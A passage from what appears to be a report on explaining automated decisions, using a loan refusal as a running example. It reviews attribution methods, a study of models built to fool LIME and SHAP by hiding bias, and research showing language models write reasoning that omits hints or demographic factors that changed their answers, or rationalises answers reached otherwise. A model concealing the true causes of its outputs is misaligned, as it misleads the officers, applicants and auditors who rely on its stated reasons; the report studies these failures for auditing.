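where y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first part penalises files that miss this score, and the second penalises files that differ a lot from her real one. The computer solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the score is close enough to y′. Starting the search from different random points can produce several counterfactuals.

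The distance they recommend is

d(x, x′) = Σ |x(k) − x′(k)| / MAD(k)

where MAD(k), the median absolute deviation, measures how much people typically differ on factor k. Dividing by it puts debts and years on a common scale. If the deviation were 3,500 for debts and two years for time in the job, paying off 7,000 would count as a distance of 2, and seven more years in the job as 3.5.

The choice of distance can change the answer substantially. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then searched for changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to its two possible values, one student would have needed an earlier grade average of 8.4 and another −1.6. With the distance above, the search changed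 only exam scores and, for the two Black students, race.

The counterfactuals for the three white students did not mention race, although the same network had produced all five predictions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but that race may still matter when the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Anyone with access to the model can easily verify a counterfactual by running the model on the altered file, but a true counterfactual may still omit the most important factor.

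### Heat maps that barely depended on the model

For images, many methods produce a heat map of the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depended on the model at all. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time starting from the output, and redrew the heat map after each step. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so its heat map for the same picture ought to change.

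The maps stayed almost the same with two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, while plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. On new pictures these networks did no better than guessing, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a trained model. Viewers find such a map plausible because it outlines an object they already know is in the picture, such as a bird.

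Later research raised doubts about the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depended on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that noise scores very well because random maps never resemble one another. They also blurred the parts of each image that a map marked as important and measured how much the prediction changed. By this measure, Guided Backpropagation beat several methods that had done better under randomisation. They argue that randomising a network's upper layers should leave even a faithful map partly intact, because the lower layers still ignore the same parts of the image.

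Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing it as necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary check. Passing may not even be necessary if the same method can fail on one task and pass on another. The 2018 experiments are still good evidence that a convincing heat map may reveal little about the model, but they are weaker evidence about which method to choose.

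### Models built to hide what they use

LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial files, and many of these don't resemble any real person's. An altered file might describe a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. It trains a detector to recognise artificial files and then deploys a model with two parts:

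- if the file looks real, use the biased model f(x)
- if the file looks artificial, use the harmless model ψ(x)

Real applicants get biased decisions, while the explanation method mostly sees the harmless model.

In their test on the COMPAS data, which cover 6,172 defendants, the biased model used only race, and the harmless one used a meaningless factor the researchers had made up. LIME ranked the meaningless factor first for every defendant in the test set. The attack worked less often against SHAP, which still failed to rank race first in 84 percent of cases. On German loan records, where the biased model used only gender, the attack worked in 91 percent of cases against LIME and 85 percent against SHAP. Hiding the bias from SHAP also changed the loan model's decisions, so the disguised model agreed with the original biased one on only 80 percent of applicants.

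Recent work has confirmed this weakness and offered repairs. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the COMPAS attack and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that detected hidden bias better. In *Rule of Thumb* (2026), Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues recreated the attack in ten experiments on credit and criminal justice. In nine of them, LIME and SHAP ranked the hidden factor first in at most 5 percent of cases. Their own method, also called Rule of Thumb, ranked it first in more than 89 percent of cases in every experiment, and in all cases in six of them.

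Rule of Thumb doesn't create artificial files, so the detector has none to find. It fits a single additive model to decisions the system has already made about real people, while hiding some factors at random. A factor's importance is how much knowing that factor helps to predict the system's decision.

But a factor can help predict a decision without having caused it. If young applicants usually have short job records, knowing an applicant's age would help predict a refusal even if the bank's model never received it. Rawal and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method can include information the system never received. This helps an auditor who wants to know which groups a system refuses more often. But as an account of what the model did, an explanation that includes such information has the same flaw Rudin found in ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS.

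### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree about the same prediction. One recalled a loan refusal in which one explanation counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it against. Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four data sets. One of their measures was

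feature agreement = (number of factors in both top-k lists) / k

and stricter measures also required the factors to have the same rank or sign. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both used large patches of the picture, so disagreement isn't inevitable.

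Explanation methods can still disagree, though. Rawal and colleagues explain one diabetes prediction in two ways. Blood glucose is the most important factor in both the SHAP and Rule of Thumb explanations, but the patient's age of 30 raises the predicted risk according to SHAP and lowers it according to Rule of Thumb. Both may be right, because SHAP measures what happens when the age changes and Rule of Thumb measures what the age reveals about the likely output. A patient who read only one explanation would not know that the effect of age could also be measured the other way.

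Retraining a model can also change the explanation. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when factors are closely correlated, no ranking of their overall importance can at once include every factor, be faithful to the model and stay stable under retraining. In their credit example, a lender retrains the same kind of model 20 times on the same data, changing only the random starting point. SHAP can then rank income first about half the time and the debt-to-income ratio first the other half. They found such instability in 68 percent of 77 public data sets.

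They propose averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 models, which makes such reversals rare but leaves interchangeable factors tied. The average would suit a bank that wants to describe how it lends in general. It would be less useful to the refused applicant, because her refusal came from a single model and the average could hide the factor that model used. The 20 models did differ, and SHAP had not misdescribed any of them.

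*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes another way to remove disagreement, which is to train the model so that different explanation methods agree about it. But methods can agree and still miss the same thing, as LIME and SHAP both did in the attacks on them. Asking people which explanation looks right doesn't show what the model did either. Rawal and colleagues compared explanations of a model that predicts Indian court appeals with passages that law students had marked as important. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and LIME 0.62. Rawal and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure agreement with the students rather than the quality of the explanations. This report calls such agreement plausibility. The model might still rely on words that no law student would mark.

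### What an attribution leaves open

The Shapley values in the loan case depend on just four scores, so they would be the same whatever the model did with debts between 4,000 and 11,000. One model with these four scores might approve the applicant once her debts fell to 10,000, and another only at 5,000. A third might lower her score when she paid off the first 1,000. Her debts would have a share of −0.12 in all three, so she can't tell from that figure how much to pay off.

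Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this point. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. "Complete" here means that the shares add up to the gap between the output and the average output for the reference. "Linear" means that if a model merely adds up a separate effect for each factor, each share depends only on that factor's own effect. Suppose someone uses only such an attribution to decide between two claims about how the model behaves near a particular case, for instance that its score rises or falls with income. Then

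specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where the two terms are the guaranteed chances of being right when the first claim is true and when the second is true. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit. The attribution therefore can't guarantee a better result than guessing.

The proof relies on flexible models, such as neural networks of reasonable size. For any behaviour near the applicant's file and any attribution value, it constructs a model that has both, by adjusting the model's output between her file and the reference. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that only adds up weighted factors, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. It also describes the worst case, and attributions may be more reliable for a real model.

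Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, one of them about credit approval. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a factor would increase the output, and whether the output responded to the factor at all. In almost every experiment, predictions based on SHAP were about as accurate as guessing. LIME and plain gradients, which use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, did much better on some of the tabular data sets but no better than guessing on images. The networks trained on tabular data were small, so the results may not apply to the tree-based models that many lenders use.

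They suggest running the model on inputs chosen to answer the specific question. The bank could find out how much the refused applicant must repay by running its model with debts of 10,000, 9,000, and so on down to 4,000. Those seven runs would give her a better answer than the 500 that SHAP uses by default. The method takes many more runs when many inputs could matter together. In one of their examples, reliably detecting whether a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels takes about 20,000 runs.

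### Choosing the convenient explanation

A bank that explains its own refusals chooses the method, the reference and which counterfactual to send, and it usually has an interest in avoiding complaints. Suppose the applicant has already paid off 7,000 of her debts, but the bank's figure is out of date. The bank could send her either of two letters, both reporting correctly calculated Shapley values. If it compares her with the typical applicant, the letter will give her debts as the main reason, and she may notice the error. If it compares her with the person who also owes 11,000, the letter will mention only her time in the job, and nothing in it will prompt her to check the debt figure.

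This can happen without anyone at the bank intending it, for example if staff try several settings and keep the ones that lead to the fewest disputes. No accepted rule would stop them. When Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists and researchers pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86 percent of responses the participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way of deciding.

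Outside auditors who can't run the real system have a similar problem. They often train a stand-in model on the system's past outputs and explain the stand-in. The news organisation The Markup audited Amazon's product rankings this way. When Rawal and colleagues repeated the audit, they built several stand-ins with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.72, and SHAP gave the factors different importance depending on the stand-in. An auditor could choose the stand-in that made Amazon look worst, and Amazon could respond with one that made it look better.

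*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes "fairwashing", in which a company builds a second model that makes nearly the same predictions as an unfair one but has fair-looking explanations. According to the review, companies can do this even when the public can see the predictions, as long as auditors rely on post hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

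Rudin sees such failures as a reason to stop using black boxes for these decisions. A bank that keeps one could at least choose its explanation method and reference before it refuses anyone, publish both, and use approved applicants as the reference. An auditor could also compare the model's decisions across many real applicants' files. This would expose the disguised models that Slack and colleagues built, because those models still discriminate against real people. Wachter and colleagues also favour using large-scale statistics to find systematic bias. But as Rawal and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act does not always let regulators test a model on new inputs, so they may have to rely on the outputs they are given.

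### When a simplified account is good enough

The designers of these methods offered them as approximations, not complete descriptions. Lundberg and Lee argue that people need a simpler approximation of a complex model because they couldn't understand the model itself. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation usually can't be completely faithful without describing the whole model, and ask only that it match the model's behaviour on cases similar to the one being explained. The refused applicant would learn something true and useful from "your debts counted most, and your short time in the job made things worse", even though it gives no numbers.

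I think this defence works best when an explanation only has to suggest where to look. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94 percent accuracy on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from the posts' headers. The developers could confirm the problem by counting, even if LIME hadn't measured each word's influence exactly. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism.

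The defence also works when the model is nearly a weighted sum. For an exact weighted sum of independent factors, the SHAP value is simply

φ(i) = weight(i) × (the applicant's value − the average value)

which anyone can check. When the model is more complicated, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the simple sum fits the nearby scores and showing the result alongside the explanation. In the miniature loan example with equal weights, the sum misses each of the four scores by only 0.01. A loan officer could reasonably use it to understand those four cases, but it would still be silent about debts of 8,000.

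A simplified explanation is riskier when the applicant has to act on it. Before she spends years paying off debts, the bank should run the model on her file as it would look with those debts paid, and tell her that a later model may decide differently. If she wants the refusal overturned, even an accurate attribution would rarely be enough, for the reasons Freiesleben and colleagues gave.

A decision-maker cannot rely on a simplified explanation to show that a factor played no part in a decision. The explanation may leave out minor influences, and a prohibited influence that is minor in one case can still affect thousands of people. For example, a SHAP chart may give age a share of zero because the applicant is the same age as the reference case used for comparison.

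## Whether a generative model's stated reasons produced its answer

When a language model writes that it recommends refusing a loan because of heavy debts, no one has measured whether the debts influenced the recommendation, so researchers test this separately. Most of their tests use chains of thought on multiple-choice questions, but a bank could run nearly all of them on its credit memos.

### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

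Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the output. They split this definition into four conditions, and the memo recommending refusal could fail any of them.

| Condition | What it requires | How the loan memo could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a stated step would change the answer. | Someone rewrites the step about debts to call them light, and the model still recommends refusal. |
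| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the stated reasoning. | A branch manager's note settled the recommendation, and the model wrote reasons to fit it. |
| Completeness | The explanation includes every critical cause. | The memo mentions the applicant's debts but not her religion, which also counted against her. |
| Soundness | The reasoning meets the relevant standards, such as logic or law. | The memo misapplies the bank's lending policy. |

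A simplified memo is complete if it keeps the causes that mattered, even if it leaves out other internal calculations. Barez and colleagues are less clear about soundness. They write that it isn't a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly, but also that all four conditions are jointly necessary. The first position makes more sense for a bank, because if the model misapplied the lending policy, the loan officer needs an accurate report of that mistake.

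An explanation can fail some conditions and meet others. In one example, a model working out the perimeter of a triangle writes that the longest side is 16 cm, then adds up the sides using the correct length of 13 cm. The final answer is right, but following the written steps would not produce it, so part of the calculation must have happened elsewhere. A careful reader can spot this fault in the text, but researchers have to run experiments to find a cause that the explanation omits.

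### Planting a hint

The usual way to test for an omitted cause is to supply one:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint in the prompt that favours a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the written explanations in those cases mention the hint.

For a credit memo, the hint could be a line saying that the branch manager expects a refusal.

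Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early version in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B on the next question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

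In 2025 Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 percent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 percent. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) used other hints and reported rates of 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which has no such training. Reasoning models seem to mention hints more often, though they still omit many.

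The length of an explanation does not indicate whether it is faithful. When Chua and Evans compared pairs of responses from the same model, the unfaithful one was shorter in 69 to 82 percent of pairs, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues, however, found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer.

Tests from 2026 cover many more models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 questions with six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7 percent of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 percent of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The kind of hint matters too. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than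 2 percent of helpful ones.

Reasoning models write a long draft, which users may not see, before their final answer. Young also ran a keyword search on both and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the drafts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, though some of the difference may come from final answers being shorter. In either case, a loan officer who received only the finished memo would miss most of the acknowledgments, so a bank that wants to know what influenced a recommendation should keep the draft.

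Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025 and found that they mentioned a planted hint in 20.7 percent of trials. The rate was 2.0 percent for GPT-5.2 and 48.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint, so these figures are not comparable with the others. A faithful explanation need not mention a hint that didn't affect the answer, so GPT-5.2's low rate doesn't by itself show that its reasoning was unfaithful.

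Mehta also tried to get the models to disclose more. Telling them someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference. Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100 percent, but 68.2 percent of responses to questions without any hint also counted as reporting one. The instruction also reduced accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. Mehta's program searched for words such as "hint" and "metadata", so it may have counted responses saying there was no hint, which would inflate both rates. Still, a bank shouldn't expect a faithful memo just by asking the model to list everything that influenced it.

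### Cutting and altering the written steps

A hint test can reveal an omitted cause, but it doesn't show whether the steps that the model did write had any effect. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by tampering with the steps. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

1. Have the model write its reasoning and then choose an answer.
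2. Cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn, and ask for an answer based on what is left.
3. In a separate test, replace one sentence with a mistaken version, let the model continue from there, and ask for an answer.
4. Count how often the answer differs from the original one.

In one question, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2 percent. When the researchers changed the 24 to 20 in its reasoning, the model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent. The written steps clearly affected the answer in this case.

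They often had much less effect. The last column below shows roughly what share of answers changed, averaged over all the places where Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning.

| Questions | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Effect of cutting the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| Logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
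| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| Easy school science | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The model's answer with full reasoning differed from its answer with no reasoning more than 60 percent of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of science questions. It could answer the science questions without writing anything, so its explanations there had little effect on its answers. The refused applicant's file, with its two bad figures, is probably more like the science questions than the algebra problems.

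Larger models also produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, possibly because they needed the reasoning steps less. These results are from 2023, and Barez and colleagues describe later evidence on the effect of model size as mixed.

Lanham and colleagues checked two other ways the steps might mislead a reader. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to see whether the model merely benefited from the extra computation that a longer text allows, but its accuracy did not improve. They also reworded the reasoning to see whether the exact phrasing carried information that people couldn't see, and the model did about as well as before. The first finding may not hold for every model, since Barez and colleagues cite later work in which meaningless filler text did help models, particularly ones with special training.

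Either result of such a test can mislead. An edited explanation may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer could change because the text is unfamiliar and not because the step was important. An unchanged answer does not prove that the step was unimportant either. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 when asked for the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". The model may have used that fact originally and then reached 12 by another route after the deletion.

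### Contradictions that nobody planted

Planted hints are artificial, and a model's explanations might be more accurate when nobody is trying to mislead it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. Fifteen leading models and one model without assistant training each answered every question ten times.

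Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it usually also answered no, incorrectly. The stated reason in one of those responses was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other cases, models gave the same film different release dates, depending on which date supported the answer.

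The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, its answers to similar questions had to lean towards yes or no, and that leaning had to give the wrong answer on the question it did worse on. By this standard, 13.49 percent of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 0.04 percent, or two pairs, with a small allowance for reasoning before it answered, and slightly higher with the largest allowance. In some cases, the larger allowance led the model to make up reasons for answering questions it had declined with the smaller one.

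Changing the order of a question might also change which facts the model recalls, and the model could then reach a different answer for the reasons it states. The researchers think this doesn't explain everything, because the leaning was systematic and they could partly detect it inside the models before any reasoning began.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04 percent on the paired questions can't be compared directly with its result in the hint test, where it failed to mention the hint about 75 percent of the time. The hint test includes only answers that a known influence had changed, while the paired questions also include everything the model got right without difficulty and can reveal only one influence, a preference for yes or no. A bank could adapt the paired questions by asking a model whether the bank should approve an application and, separately, whether it should refuse it. If the model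 answered yes to both with a persuasive argument each time, neither argument would deserve much trust.

### Why written reasons and computation come apart

Researchers can sometimes trace how a model reached an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path in the network estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and the model combines them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

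The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, so its explanation correctly describes how people add. It learned to do arithmetic separately during training, and nothing required its method to match its explanation. Similarly, a language model trained on thousands of credit memos could write the reasons a loan officer would give, whatever produced its own recommendation.

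The structure of these models also makes it hard to explain their answers completely. Barez and colleagues point out that a network processes information in many places at once, while a written explanation presents one step after another. Several routes can lead to the same answer, and the written explanation usually covers only one. Some of the evidence comes from small models and may not apply fully to larger ones, but Barez and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist because the basic design is the same.

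Steps written before an answer can still be a rationalisation of it, because a model can select the end of a text before writing the middle. Anthropic found that when Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, it had selected the final word, "rabbit", before starting the second line. When the researchers suppressed that concept inside the network, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

The same thing can happen with a calculation. The researchers gave the model a problem involving the cosine of a large number, which it couldn't easily calculate, and suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, because that value would lead to the suggested answer. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the computation the researchers saw in the network. The same model can therefore give both faithful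 and unfaithful explanations, and readers can't tell them apart from the text alone.

Tracing is far too slow for routine use. In 2025, understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. Tracing also captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests do not distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. Any short explanation leaves things out, and one that omits the hint may still correctly describe other parts of the reasoning. They repeated the hint test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80 percent of the explanations failed it. They then examined those failures with other methods.

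In one test, researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings, and 60 percent in one. In another test, they made the model unlearn a single reasoning step, then asked it to answer without writing out any reasoning. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the explanations they could test contained a step that changed the answer when it was unlearned. Many explanations that didn't mention the hint therefore still contained reasoning that affected the answer.

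They also measured how likely a model is to mention the hint at least once if it gets several attempts. If c of n explanations mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a hint about a professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 0.9 for one model after 16 attempts, though it stayed below 0.5 for the other two. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions are a matter of compression. For hints hidden in formatting, more attempts made little difference.

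This is weak evidence for their conclusion, because the formula's value rises with k for any model that mentions the hint occasionally. Suppose the bank generates 20 memos and 2 of them mention the branch manager's note. The chance that at least one of ten memos mentions the note is 76 percent, but a loan officer who reads one memo has only a 10 percent chance of learning about it. The bank could still use the measure as the basis for an easy check, by generating many memos on the same file and looking for influences that only a few of them mention.

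Their last method separates two ways in which a hint can affect an answer. In the loan case, let p be the chance that the model recommends refusal:

- direct effect = p(file with note, old reasoning) − p(file without note, old reasoning)
- indirect effect = p(file without note, new reasoning) − p(file without note, old reasoning)

The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the note, and the new reasoning is what it wrote with the note. Suppose p is 0.30 without the note, 0.45 when the bank adds the note but keeps the old reasoning, and 0.60 when it leaves out the note but inserts the new reasoning. The direct effect is 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so most of the note's influence passes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning contains no mention of the note.

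Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three models on every set of questions when the hint was a professor's opinion. This is good evidence that the written steps influenced the answers. It would not help the loan officer much, though, because she would read arguments that did push the model towards refusal but would not learn that the manager's note had produced them.

Their evidence comes mostly from small models, with a partial repeat on two larger ones. The program they used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31 percent of the real mentions, and only 36 percent of those it reported were real. They repeated two of the tests using only explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions held.

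Part of this dispute is about definitions. Barez and colleagues make completeness a condition of faithfulness, so an explanation that omits a decisive hint is unfaithful by definition, while Zaman and Srivastava treat such an omission as a separate fault from unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues also describe some incomplete explanations as "lossy, not false" and useful once someone has validated them. But if the applicant's religion changed the decision, she has the same complaint about the memo under either definition.

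### Different scorers, different rates

Researchers also have to decide what counts as mentioning a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) took 10,276 explanations from cases where the model had switched to the hinted answer and scored each one in three ways.

| Method of scoring | All cases | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5-27B | Hints that appeal to the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
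| Keyword search | 74.4% | 91.6% | 97.5% | 96.8% |
| Keyword search, then a panel of three language models | 82.6% | 94.8% | 98.9% | 97.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge | 69.7% | 74.8% | 68.3% | 53.9% |

Qwen3.5-27B was the most faithful of the 12 models according to the panel and came seventh according to Claude. DeepSeek-R1's lowest rate here is almost twice the 39 percent reported by Chen and colleagues, who used different prompts and a different version of the model.

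The gap was widest for hints about the user's opinion. Two scorers will agree on some cases by luck, so Young measured their agreement with

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by luck) / (1 − agreement expected by luck)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than luck. The panel and Claude agreed on 56.5 percent of these cases. Luck alone would have produced about 53.7 percent, so κ was only 0.06. In 883 cases the panel counted an explanation as faithful and Claude did not, while the reverse happened twice.

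The keyword search counts any mention of the hint, whereas Young intended the Claude judge to count only explanations that treat the hint as a reason for the answer. A memo that mentions that the branch manager expects a refusal, but justifies the refusal entirely by the applicant's debts, would pass the first standard and fail the second. The second standard is more useful to a bank because the officer needs to know that the note affected the recommendation.

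A single faithfulness rate therefore means little without the scoring method, and comparing rates from different studies isn't a reliable way to rank models. But even under the most lenient method, 17.4 percent of the explanations failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer.

### How much research relies on written reasoning

Barez and colleagues estimated how often researchers treat chain of thought as a true account of a model's reasoning. They collected 1,000 papers, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, that mentioned the technique in their abstracts. They then used GPT-4o to sort the papers, based on excerpts from each, by how much their claims depended on chain of thought.

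In 217 papers, the method or a safety argument would fail if the written reasoning were unfaithful. Most of these used the reasoning as part of a method, for example to diagnose a model's errors, and 31 relied on it for safety, human oversight or deployment. Another 152 papers presented the reasoning to readers as an explanation but did not rely on it for anything else. The share of papers relying on the reasoning did not decline over the period.

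Reliance was more common in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers, and in research on autonomous robots and vehicles, at 14 of 37. The figure for law and finance was 3 of 13, a sample too small to say much about lending. People checked the results in these fields, but the overall count depends on GPT-4o's reading of excerpts. The count also covers researchers' claims, not what hospitals and banks do.

The medical papers describe systems that read a scan, estimate the risk of lung cancer and write out the steps of a diagnosis. These steps may help a doctor check the result, but they don't show that the system relied on the tumour rather than an irrelevant feature of the image.

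### Hidden influences on decisions about people

Most of these tests use hints that have little to do with real decisions, but an explanation might also omit more serious influences, such as sex, ethnicity or religion. In *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of immigration decisions, language models produced statements that gender should not influence the outcome. Yet their choices between applicants slightly favored women, as human evaluators' choices had in earlier research. The models' choices did not show those evaluators' bias against applicants from Iraq, Somalia and Sudan.

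The study that found the effect of religion on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions also looked for influences that nobody had specified in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search:

1. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes features that might affect the decisions.
2. It describes how to add or remove each feature, and the researchers use this to generate two versions of many applications.
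3. The model under test decides on both versions and gives its reasoning.
4. The researchers compare the cases in which the two decisions differ.
5. They discard any feature that the reasoning cites in more than 30 percent of those cases.

If a feature has no effect, the differences in the fourth step should go in both directions about equally often. Suppose that out of 2,500 pairs of loan applications, the model approves only the woman in 100 and only the man in 50. The test statistic is

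(100 − 50)² / (100 + 50) ≈ 16.7

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about one time in 20. The study required much stronger evidence than that because it tested many features. In this invented example, women would have an advantage of 50 in 2,500, or 2 percentage points.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, university admissions and loans. The loan applications were synthetic. These are some of the influences on loan decisions that the models' reasoning mostly failed to cite:

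| Feature | Models affected | Advantage in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Proficient English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| A formal tone in the application | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Belonging to an ethnic minority, or having a name that suggests it | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |

Across all three tasks, every hidden influence of sex favoured women and every hidden influence of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. The direction may partly reflect other differences between the versions, and it could change with the next model. If the bank refused a man because of his sex, he would have the same complaint as a woman refused because of hers, and neither could tell from the memo that sex had affected the decision.

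Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic facts much more often than the other models. In loan cases it sometimes wrote that they were irrelevant to the financial assessment. The search counts such a remark as a mention and discards the feature, even if the feature affected the decision. In that case, an officer who read the remark would be worse off than one who read nothing, because she would be falsely reassured.

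Training a model to reason at length did not clearly reduce the hidden influences on its decisions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many hidden influences on loan decisions as a related model without that training, though not the same ones.

To check their method, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain features, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret preferences and correctly discarded all 40 open ones. It can miss features that the first language model doesn't propose. It can also be misled when an edit changes more than the intended feature. A quality check found this problem in 42 percent of the proposed features, which the researchers discarded.

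Some hidden influences may also be legitimate. An employer could have good reasons to prefer fluent English for a job that involves writing to customers. Fluent English is harder to justify as a reason to approve a loan, and a bank that found this influence would have to decide whether to remove it. An influence of 2 percentage points would change the outcome for about 2,000 of every 100,000 applicants.

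## Whether explanations help people decide better

Suppose a model advises a loan officer on 100 applications and is right about 80 of them. She overrules it on 5 of its 20 errors, which corrects them, and on 8 of its 80 correct answers, which spoils them. Her score is

80 + 5 − 8 = 77

so the bank would have done better if she had followed the model every time. She over-relied on the model in the 15 cases where she accepted a wrong answer, and under-relied on it in the 8 where she rejected a right one. An explanation helps only if it improves this balance, and it can do so in very different ways.

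| Effect of the explanation | Errors she overrules | Correct answers she overrules | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 77 |
| All advice becomes more convincing | 2 of 20 | 3 of 80 | 79 |
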